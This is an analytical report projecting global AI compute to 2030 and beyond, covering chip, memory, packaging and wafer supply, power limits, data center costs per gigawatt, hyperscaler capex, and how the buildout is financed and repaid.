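The table projects the stock at three growth rates for compute additions. In the low case, chips improve 1.35x a year but makers produce the same number each year. The middle case adds 1.25x annual growth in the number produced, which is what Dean expected after 2027. The high case continues the growth seen since 2024. The last two columns assume a 90-day run, and the last also assumes that the run uses 2.5% of the world's operating chips, the middle share from the section on how developers divide their compute.

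| Case | Growth in additions | Sold by end of 2030 | Probably running | Share needed for 2e29 FLOP | Largest run at a 2.5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.35x a year | 350 million | 290–320 million | 10–11% | 4.7e28 FLOP |
| Middle | 1.7x a year | 640 million | 490–560 million | about 6% | 8.1e28 FLOP |
| High | 2.5x a year | about 2 billion | 1.3–1.6 billion | 2.0–2.5% | 2.2e29 FLOP |

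The world will have enough chips for the run in all three cases, but only in the high case could a developer do it without using an unusually large share of them. With 8% of the world's chips, the high share from the same section, the largest run would be 1.5e29 FLOP in the low case and 2.6e29 in the middle one. Stretching the run to 146 days wouldn't help, because it would take just as much of the year's compute.

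The expected power supply could run 280 million chips, fewer than even the low case provides. Twice as much new power would support only about as many chips as the middle case provides. Power is therefore at least as likely as chip supply to limit the total, unless chip production falls short of the low case.

### Could memory and packaging keep up?

Memory makers don't have to increase output as fast as computing power grows. Nvidia's shipments are set to rise only 1.3x in 2026, from 4.5 million chips to 5.9 million, so most of its growth in computing power comes from making each chip faster.

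The new Rubin generation has 288 GB of HBM, the same as the B300, but performs 17.5e15 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. That is nearly nine times the speed of an H100, so Rubin needs only about 33 GB of HBM for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 115 GB for the B300.

If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 had 288 GB of HBM, together they would need 1.7 billion GB. Nvidia used about three-quarters of the world's HBM at the end of 2025. At that share, the world total for 2026 would be about 2.3 billion GB. The next table shows how much HBM makers would need to supply in 2030 if every new chip used memory as sparingly as Rubin.

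| Case | New H100-equivalents in 2030 | HBM needed in 2030 | Growth in HBM output from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 million | 3.6 billion GB | 1.1x a year |
| Middle | 280 million | 9 billion GB | 1.4x a year |
| High | 1.3 billion | 42 billion GB | 2.1x a year |

The HBM market grew 1.9x, from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though some of that growth came from a shift to more expensive memory. Growth of 1.4x a year therefore looks achievable once new production lines open. Doubling output every year until 2030 would be much harder, because the industry is already sold out.

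However, designers might use the savings to add memory to each chip rather than to make more chips, because memory speeds up inference. They added memory between the H200 and the B300. If each H100-equivalent still needed 115 GB in 2030, even the middle case would require HBM output to grow 1.9x a year.

Analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and expect 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity keeps growing about 1.4x a year and the computing power per packaged wafer grows 1.35x a year, the total computing power of its output will grow 1.9x a year, a little faster than in the middle case.

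Packages are also getting larger. For 2026, TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the largest area it can print at once, and for 2028, 14 times that area. Each 2028 package will take up about 2.5 times as much of a packaging wafer as a 2026 one and can hold more logic and memory, so counting finished chips will increasingly understate the computing power TSMC packages.

### Taking wafers from phones and computers

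Logic has been easier to get because AI chip designers share factories with makers of phones, computers and networking equipment, and can outbid them instead of waiting for a new factory. Logic dies were only 13% to 14% of component costs in 2024 and 2025, so doubling the price of every wafer would raise total component costs by about that much. The increase would be an even smaller share of the finished chip's price, which is tens of thousands of dollars.

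How much AI could grow this way depends on the computing power each wafer yields. The world produced about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, according to Epoch's quarterly estimates. The four designers' 11% share is about 420,000 wafers, and chip makers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, or roughly 31 for each of those wafers. If this number rises 1.35x a year, as Dean assumed for chip performance, it will be 4.5 times as high in 2030, or about 139.

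| Case | Wafers AI would need in 2030 | Compared with all leading-edge wafers made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 million | 21% |
| Middle | 2.0 million | 52% |
| High | 9.3 million | 240% |

Suppose AI could take at most 60% of leading-edge wafers, leaving the rest for phones, computers, and the processors and network chips that AI data centers also need. With total output fixed at its 2025 level, AI would get 2.3 million wafers in 2030, enough for about 320 million new H100-equivalents. The middle case needs 280 million, so taking wafers from other products could supply it without an increase in total wafer output. If computing power per wafer grew 1.5x a year, the limit would be about 540 million H100-equivalents.

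The high case would still need far more wafers. The industry would have to make about 15 million in 2030, four times as many as in 2025, for AI to need no more than 60% of them. Output would have to grow 32% a year. It grew by about half in 2025, but partly because TSMC was still filling 3 nm factories it had already built. A new leading-edge factory started in December 2026 would open around 2031, so the high case depends mostly on factories that are already under construction.

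Shortages could appear sooner on the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, while Rubin uses 3 nm. At the late-2025 rate, the world makes about 1.8 million 3 nm wafers a year. If nearly all AI chips were on 3 nm in 2027, they would take 56% of that supply in the middle case and 82% in the high case. TSMC can convert older production lines, but this takes time, and Nvidia plans to move to an even newer process in 2028.

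Making more of the newest wafers also takes more lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects these machines to be the main limit on AI compute by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an automated summary of an interview with him. His argument fits the calculation for the high case but applies less to the middle case, where most of the wafers for AI chips can be ones that other customers would have used.

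### Google's and Amazon's chips

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was probably a little over a fifth of the AI computing power added worldwide that quarter. Broadcom's shipments doubled in computing power from the previous quarter. The number of chips rose 65%, and faster models accounted for the rest of the increase.

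These shipments are already part of the world total, so adding them to the projection would count them twice. TPUs need the same TSMC wafers, packaging and HBM as Nvidia's chips. While those parts are scarce, making more TPUs largely means making fewer Nvidia chips. Patel says Nvidia reserved TSMC's capacity early and left Google short. A rival design adds to the world's computing power only if it gets more out of the same parts or uses parts that other designers don't want.

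CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a claim by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that the newest TPU, the 8i, performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. He is selling the TPU, so the claim needs independent tests. If it holds up, shifting production from Nvidia to Google would change the world's total compute little, though more competition could lower prices.

Amazon's Trainium chips have similar needs. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Amazon received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, which would be at least 1.3 million H100-equivalents, but the Trainium figures are the least certain in Epoch's sales database. Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips of their own, and OpenAI's first began shipping in 2026.

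Tan has also said strong demand could double Broadcom's AI business in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). If its chip revenue doubles and performance per dollar improves by 35% to 49%, the computing power it sells will grow 2.7x to 3.0x. That would help Google and Anthropic, but the whole industry might not be able to grow as fast, because parts that go to Broadcom aren't available to Nvidia or AMD.

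### If production in Taiwan stopped

TSMC makes most of its leading-edge chips in Taiwan, so a war, a blockade or a major earthquake there could stop most of the world's AI chip production. No other company could quickly replace TSMC, since it makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips and does nearly all of the packaging.

Suppose additions follow the middle case until the end of 2027 and then stop. The world would have about 109 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day run of 2e29 FLOP would need 29% of them, and a run with the usual 2.5% share would reach only 1.7e28 FLOP. Training could continue on the existing chips, but it would have to compete with every other use of a fixed supply.

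In the middle case, even a one-year halt in production, followed by a return to its previous growth, would reduce the total sold by the end of 2030 from 640 million to about 370 million, which is close to the low case. The calculation leaves out damage to factories, which could take years to repair.

### Export controls and Huawei

American export controls affect where AI chips go more than how many the world makes. If the United States stops a shipment to China, the same wafers and memory can usually supply another customer. The controls also make it harder for China to build an independent supply, because Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, probably won't get beyond processes comparable to 5 nm this decade.

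Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even this output depends on foreign parts and cheaper substitutes for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the chips use HBM made in China. Another 430,000 use older HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and 750,000 use slower memory.

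Huawei says it can't meet demand even within China. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and plans to use them mainly for inference. Filling the order could take more than a year, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a more concrete measure of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Its computing capacity is 5.5% of the latest estimate for Colossus 2, down from 7% in November.

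Horinger's chips could in principle complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, more than a year after xAI released that model. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's less mature software usually gets less out of each chip. Horinger should reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, a little over two years after Colossus 1 opened with 100,000. The next building would raise Horinger's total to 141,000 in February 2028, when Colossus 1 will have had 200,000 for three years.

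Electricity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Horinger's four buildings with dense cooling can cool 286 MW of equipment, well above the power its chips now use, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. But Horinger provides about 0.48 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, compared with 1.18 million at Colossus 2, so a site with its chips would provide only about 40% as much compute from the same power.

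Imports could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would count as three million H100s, which is over three times Huawei's 2026 output and about 9% of the computing power added worldwide that year. Imports on that scale could change who can train large models without much effect on the world total.

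## Checking the projection against the money available

The IEA's power forecast leaves room for about 90 GW of new AI capacity by the end of the decade. At roughly $47 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $4.3 trillion, or a little over $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Global spending is already close to that rate, so money would limit the buildout more than power only if spending fell below about its 2026 level. Continuing the recent growth in chip sales would be far harder to finance, because it would cost around $10 trillion in 2030 alone.

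### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because of differences in how the gigawatt is measured. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical site cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling.

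Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* gives outdated figures of $35 billion and 1.1 GW for Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, gives $39.3 billion for 1,037 MW of IT power. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $34.5 billion for 910 MW. Both Epoch AI estimates come to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. That is less than the typical $44 billion, probably because Amazon uses its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

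The most detailed breakdown comes from the research firm Bernstein, which in June 2026 priced a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems at $47.3 billion, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein put the price of one rack at about $9.1 million and the number of racks per gigawatt at 3,557. The table multiplies Bernstein's figure for each part of the rack by 3,557.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt |
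|---|---|
| Processors (GPUs) | $14.1 billion |
| Memory and storage | $11.4 billion |
| Networking | $4.5 billion |
| Rest of the rack, including its cooling and power supplies | $2.3 billion |
| Land, buildings, electrical and cooling equipment | $15.0 billion |
| Total | $47.3 billion |

The racks make up 68% of the total, the same share as computing hardware in Epoch's estimate. The list doesn't include a power plant. A West Virginia campus with one will cost $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*.

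Nvidia's figures used to look much too high. In late 2025 Nvidia was giving $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, while Bernstein estimated $35 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports Bernstein's explanation that Nvidia was probably thinking of later chips. Nvidia's and Bernstein's figures now nearly agree. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion including land, power and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Foxconn's chairman has also said $47 billion, but this doesn't look like a separate estimate, because Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the same number of racks at the same price as Bernstein.

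Bernstein estimates a cost of $47.3 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The racks use 78% of that power, so the cost per gigawatt of rack power is about $61 billion. At Bernstein's estimate, the data centers that the IEA expects by 2030 would cost $5.7 trillion, well above the IEA's forecast of $4 trillion.

The price may keep rising. In June Huang said that a gigawatt would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). OpenAI needs about 28 GW more to reach its target of 30 GW. The additional capacity would cost $1.3 trillion at Bernstein's price and $2.2 trillion to $2.8 trillion at the prices Huang expects.

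### How much companies are spending

Forecasts of 2027 capex range from $1 trillion to $1.66 trillion, and much of the difference comes from which companies they include. TrendForce's figures come from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, Moody's from Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, and JPMorgan's from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). The others come from S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Morgan Stanley, and IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). The 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

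| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $465 billion | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Moody's | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave | – | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | – | – | over $1.3 trillion |
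| Epoch AI (trend) | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | – | $770 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | Large cloud companies and specialised data center operators, not counting leased sites | – | – | $1.66 trillion |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capex | – | a little over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| IEEE ComSoc, December 2025 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | $440 billion | over $600 billion | – |

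The companies' own plans are consistent with the 2026 column. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft, $140 billion for Meta and $92.5 billion for Oracle, whose financial year ends in May. Adding CoreWeave's $38 billion brings the total for Moody's six companies to about $860 billion.

Forecasters have repeatedly raised their numbers. In January, Moody's expected the same six companies to invest $500 billion in data centers in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody’s says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's average forecast for the year's AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Part of that increase reflects higher prices rather than more compute, but a forecast for 2027 made now could easily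 be too low as well.

### What a dollar of capex buys

TrendForce's nine companies roughly doubled their capex in 2026. Chip makers sold 30 to 33 million H100-equivalents that year, 2.3 to 2.5 times the 13 million sold in 2025. Each dollar therefore bought only about 10% to 20% more computing power than the year before, compared with a long-run improvement of 35% to 49% a year. The comparison is crude because other companies also buy chips and some of the 2026 money went into buildings that will open later. About a quarter of hyperscalers' capex isn't for AI, according to CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*.

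Memory is the clearest case of higher prices. Bernstein expects the price of the high-bandwidth memory in a Vera Rubin rack to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 by 2027. It puts all the memory and storage in the rack at $3.2 million, compared with about $2 million at historical prices. The extra $1.2 million per rack adds $4.3 billion, or 10%, to the cost of a gigawatt. FactSet (2026) expects five hyperscalers to spend $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and names memory prices as one reason.

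Faster chips should more than make up for this in 2027. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs 17% more than one of Blackwell, but each rack performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations. Including the building, the cost per H100-equivalent falls from about $43,000 to $21,000. New Carlisle costs less per gigawatt, but about $48,000 per H100-equivalent.

If capex grows 60% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, and a dollar buys 1.2x to 1.4x as much compute as in 2026, chip sales measured in compute will grow 1.9x to 2.2x. That is somewhat slower than the recent 2.5x, even though the forecast puts capex above $1.5 trillion.

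### Where the money comes from

Until 2024 the hyperscalers paid for almost all of their capex from operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers' capex grew about 70% a year from the release of GPT-4 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew 23% a year. Extending both trends, Epoch expected capex to overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) would then be negative. The companies could still report profits, because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip or building over its useful life.

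| Company | When Epoch's trend had capex overtaking cash flow | What happened by the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had by June 2026 | Negative free cash flow |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Minus $42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | Minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, minus $9.1 billion in the third |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Capex exceeded operating cash flow for the first time |
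| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than the trend implied, so the five together probably crossed by the third quarter too. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). As recently as July, FactSet expected it to stay positive for the year.

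Bonds and other debt fill most of the gap. FactSet calculates that new debt covered 9% of the five hyperscalers' capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months before June 2026. JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450 billion for AI from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

Companies have also started selling shares, which they rarely needed to do before. Alphabet sold or planned to sell $84.75 billion worth in June, although $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

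Leasing shifts the initial cost of a data center from the hyperscaler to a landlord. The landlord borrows to build it, often from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the bond market and the banks. The hyperscaler signs a long lease and pays rent once the building opens. Companies now lease chips in the same way. For example, SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

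Most of these commitments don't appear as debt. According to Key4biz, the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of that measure. About $1 trillion of those commitments were data center leases that hadn't started. Al Bayan reported that after the October results, the commitments totaled more than $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in purchases. Alphabet alone had more than $1 trillion, about eight times as much as a year before.

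These totals are hard to compare with a year's capex. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and the purchases include content licences and consumer devices as well as chips and electricity. But the commitments make a sudden halt less likely, because companies have to pay for much of this capacity even if they no longer want it.

### The case that finance won't bind soon

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic paid for a large buildout while it was still small. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in the United States, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. By August 2026 Epoch could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders had arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. Anthropic didn't borrow this money itself. For the chips, the arrangement works like this:

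1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. A company set up for the deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by Apollo and buys the systems in about 16 stages as they arrive.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

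The investors are in three groups with different protection:

| Group | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B investors accepted Anthropic's own credit risk in return for a rate 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 investors received. Part of that difference reflects the A2 investors' right to be repaid first, so it is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise. Without the promise, the A2 loans would have cost at most $660 million a year more. Anthropic could have afforded that, with revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

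The buildings have separate financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. They rent it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which provides it to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The third-largest building loan, for Lake Mariner in New York, was $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. Epoch thinks that rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

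Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend the chip deal to be the first in a series that would support more than 20 GW for several developers through 2028. If the early deals perform well, later ones should be easier to finance.

The study is good evidence that lenders will accept the risk of lending to a fast-growing developer. If Anthropic repays the $34.5 billion evenly over five years at about 6%, it will pay around $8 billion a year, nearly as much as its annual revenue when it announced the plan. However, Broadcom backed 87% of the loan. If Broadcom supported 20 GW on the same terms, its backing could total well over $500 billion, less whatever Anthropic and others had already repaid. Lenders probably wouldn't rely on one supplier for that much. The series can grow to that size only if more suppliers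 share the risk or more lenders accept the terms of the B group.

The hyperscalers also have room to borrow. According to FactSet, all of them except Oracle have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If the after-dividend cash flow of Moody's six companies grows 23% a year from $644 billion in the year to June, it will reach about $880 billion in 2027. Capex of $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion would leave a gap of $120 billion to $420 billion, which looks manageable compared with the $450 billion of bonds that JPMorgan expects.

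### The case that it will

That gap grows quickly if capex does. If spending rose 1.8x again in 2028, about the rate needed to keep chip sales growing 2.5x a year, it would go from $1.3 trillion to $2.3 trillion. Cash flow would reach about $1.1 trillion, so companies would have to raise $1.2 trillion from outside that year.

Investors were already uneasy about capex in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its results, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Capex wasn't the only cause, since search advertising also disappointed. Amazon's shares fell as much as 7% after it reported $77.3 billion of capex for the quarter, about $20 billion more than analysts expected, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Microsoft's shares rose after it cut its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to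 $170 billion. Alphabet and Amazon still said they would spend considerably more in 2027.

Smaller companies have less choice. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds, the return that investors demand for holding them, approached 15% in October. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one step above speculative grade. The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* reports Moody's warning that many private credit loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, and that weaker borrowers may have to replace them at higher rates. Moody's also pointed to circular financing, in which chip makers, cloud companies and developers invest in, lend to and buy from one another. Epoch's study describes one such deal, in which Google's guarantee makes Anthropic's data centers cheaper to finance. But a collapse in demand for AI would hurt Google, Broadcom and Anthropic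 at once.

JPMorgan expects AI capex to level off in 2028 after nearly doubling in 2027. S&P Global Ratings also assumes that capex growth will slow in 2028 while revenue growth speeds up, and it doesn't expect the six companies' free cash flow to recover until 2029.

Even if spending levelled off, it could still buy more compute than the forecast power supply can run. If AI capex grew 1.9x in 2027 and then stayed flat, and compute per dollar grew 1.2x to 1.4x a year, the world would have roughly 460 to 680 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. The IEA's forecast implies enough power for about 280 million. If capex stayed at its 2026 level throughout, the total would still be 270 to 380 million. Money would therefore be the limit only if spending fell, most likely because AI companies failed to earn enough.

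### How much revenue would pay for it

How much is enough depends mainly on how long the chips last and how much of each dollar of revenue is left to pay for them. Take $1 trillion of AI capex, about what the world is spending in 2026, and split it as in Bernstein's breakdown: $680 billion for computing hardware and $320 billion for buildings and power equipment. The yearly payment that recovers an investment over n years, with a return of r on the money, is

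yearly payment = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If the required return is 8%, the hardware lasts five years and the buildings last 15, recovering the investment takes $170 billion a year for the hardware and $37 billion for the buildings, or $208 billion in total. The revenue needed is this total divided by the margin, which here means the share of revenue left after all costs except the hardware and buildings.

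| Life of the hardware | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,000 billion | $600 billion | $430 billion |
| 5 years | $690 billion | $420 billion | $300 billion |
| 7 years | $560 billion | $340 billion | $240 billion |

The middle figure, $420 billion a year, is a reasonable starting point. Hyperscalers assume their chips last five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry and others argue for three or four. Rental prices support the longer estimates so far. Nvidia chips released three to six years ago still rent at good rates, though the current shortage may be raising those rates. In a similar model by Epoch AI, a gigawatt of Blackwell servers costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion a year if it lasts seven.

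Anthropic's accounts give some support for a 50% margin. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion of revenue, spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It therefore kept 51% of its revenue before paying for compute. Most of its much larger net loss of $80.7 billion was a $72.4 billion accounting charge triggered by the rise in its own valuation.

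The next table compares the requirement with the AI revenue companies have reported. None of the 2026 figures are audited, and the quarterly ones are multiplied by four to annualize them.

| Revenue | Yearly rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | From the annual accounts in its S-1 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | over $25 billion | Unaudited, and now out of date |
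| SpaceX's AI division, third quarter of 2026 | $30 billion | Unaudited, and partly rent paid by Anthropic and Google |
| Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, increase over a year earlier | $157 billion | Unaudited, and not all from AI |

Adding these rows would count some money twice, because Anthropic pays much of its revenue to the cloud companies. If OpenAI were earning as much as Anthropic, the two would bring in about $136 billion a year, or about a third of the $420 billion. The increase in cloud revenue covers a little more than a third. By either measure, AI doesn't yet earn enough to pay for 2026's capex.

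That sounds worse than it is, because most of the chips that companies bought in 2026 will earn their first full year of revenue in 2027. Revenue in late 2026 comes mostly from earlier investment. Capex in 2025 was about half as large, so on the same assumptions it requires around $200 billion a year in revenue, which the increase in cloud revenue nearly covers. Developers' revenue is also growing faster than capex, as Anthropic's 14-fold rise shows.

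But each year of capex adds a new revenue requirement before the previous one ends. Spending $1 trillion a year for five years would require about $2 trillion of revenue a year, more than ten times the recent increase in cloud revenue.

Individual data centers look profitable as long as there is enough demand to fill them. On the middle assumptions, a gigawatt costing $47.3 billion has to bring in about $20 billion a year from final customers. Huang says it can bring in $40 billion, though he has an obvious interest in a high figure. Anthropic's contract for the West Virginia campus allows a rough check. Anthropic will pay $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, or $16 billion a year per gigawatt, and in the first half of 2026 it earned $1.82 for every dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, a gigawatt would bring in about $30 billion a year.

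The main uncertainty is whether demand will keep growing as fast as the buildout. Anthropic has already bet heavily that it will. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its latest rate. Two other accounts of the same filing gave lower totals. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists about $637 billion in contracts with named suppliers. The three totals probably include different contracts. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it can cover the first years even if its growth slows, but not the whole amount.

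### What the chip projections would cost

The previous section projected the world's chip supply at three growth rates. The next table shows how much the world would have to spend on AI in 2030 to buy the supply projected at each rate, assuming it spends $1 trillion in 2026. The first spending column assumes that the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4x a year, and the second assumes 1.2x, the upper end of the 2026 estimate.

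| Case | Growth in chip sales | Spending in 2030, at 1.4x | Spending in 2030, at 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.35x a year | $0.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Middle | 1.7x a year | $2.2 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| High | 2.5x a year | $10 trillion | $19 trillion |

The low case needs little or no growth in spending if prices move as expected. The middle case needs spending to grow about 20% a year, which is less than forecasters expect for 2027. In the high case, AI capex in 2030 would equal at least a sixth of the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. It's hard to see who would lend that much before AI had replaced a large part of those workers' labor.

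The 2e29 FLOP training run would cost much less than the buildout around it. If an H100-equivalent costs $21,000 in 2027 and the price falls 1.4x a year, the 32 million needed for the run would cost about $245 billion in 2030, close to Epoch's 2024 estimate of $200 billion. The run would use them for 90 days, so its share of that cost, plus electricity, would be around $14 billion, which Anthropic could pay from the cash it has now.

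The run would be expensive only because a developer needs so much compute for other work. If the run takes 5% of the developer's compute for the year, as in the middle case for OpenAI, the whole year's compute costs about $280 billion. A developer that spends 55% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in early 2026, would need about $510 billion of revenue in 2030 to cover that. That is 7.5 times Anthropic's latest annualized revenue of $68 billion, and reaching it would take growth of about 65% a year for four years. Anthropic is growing much faster than that today, but few companies have kept up such growth from a base that large.

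## Carrying the projection from 2030 to 2036

If compute per watt and compute per dollar both improve 1.4x a year, a machine with 100 times the computing power of the largest site of 2026 would need about 3.5 GW and $120 billion in 2036. It would be smaller than the campuses some companies already say they want. A machine with 10,000 times the computing power of the 2026 site would need about 350 GW and $12 trillion, and would use nearly three-quarters as much electricity as the United States generates.

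### Why detailed projections stop around 2030

Most of the hardware that will run in 2030 already leaves some trace. Satellites can photograph the sites due by 2028, and a chip factory started now will open around 2031, but none of this evidence covers 2036. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) argues that forecasters can extend current trends to 2030 "without too much doubt", but that later years are "increasingly murky" because 2035 will depend heavily on what happens in 2030. The paper still projects to 2050, and its 95% interval for the number of humanlike AI systems spans several orders of magnitude.

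Recent growth also can't last until 2036. AI capex of $1 trillion is almost 1% of what the world produces in a year and 3% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI. For the leading developers' compute to keep growing 4x a year, capex would eventually have to more than double annually. Even doubling from $1 trillion in 2026 would bring it to $16 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2033, more than the world economy produces today.

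Projecting to 2036 requires choosing three rates: how fast compute per watt improves, how fast compute per dollar improves, and how fast spending grows relative to the economy. For a shorter projection, existing plans can mostly supply these rates.

### The ten-year power and cost calculation

Take a site of about 1 GW that costs $35 billion, and suppose it matches Colossus 2 in June 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To give a machine M times its computing power in ten years, a developer needs

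power = 1 GW × M ÷ (yearly gain in compute per watt)^10

cost = $35 billion × M ÷ (yearly gain in compute per dollar)^10

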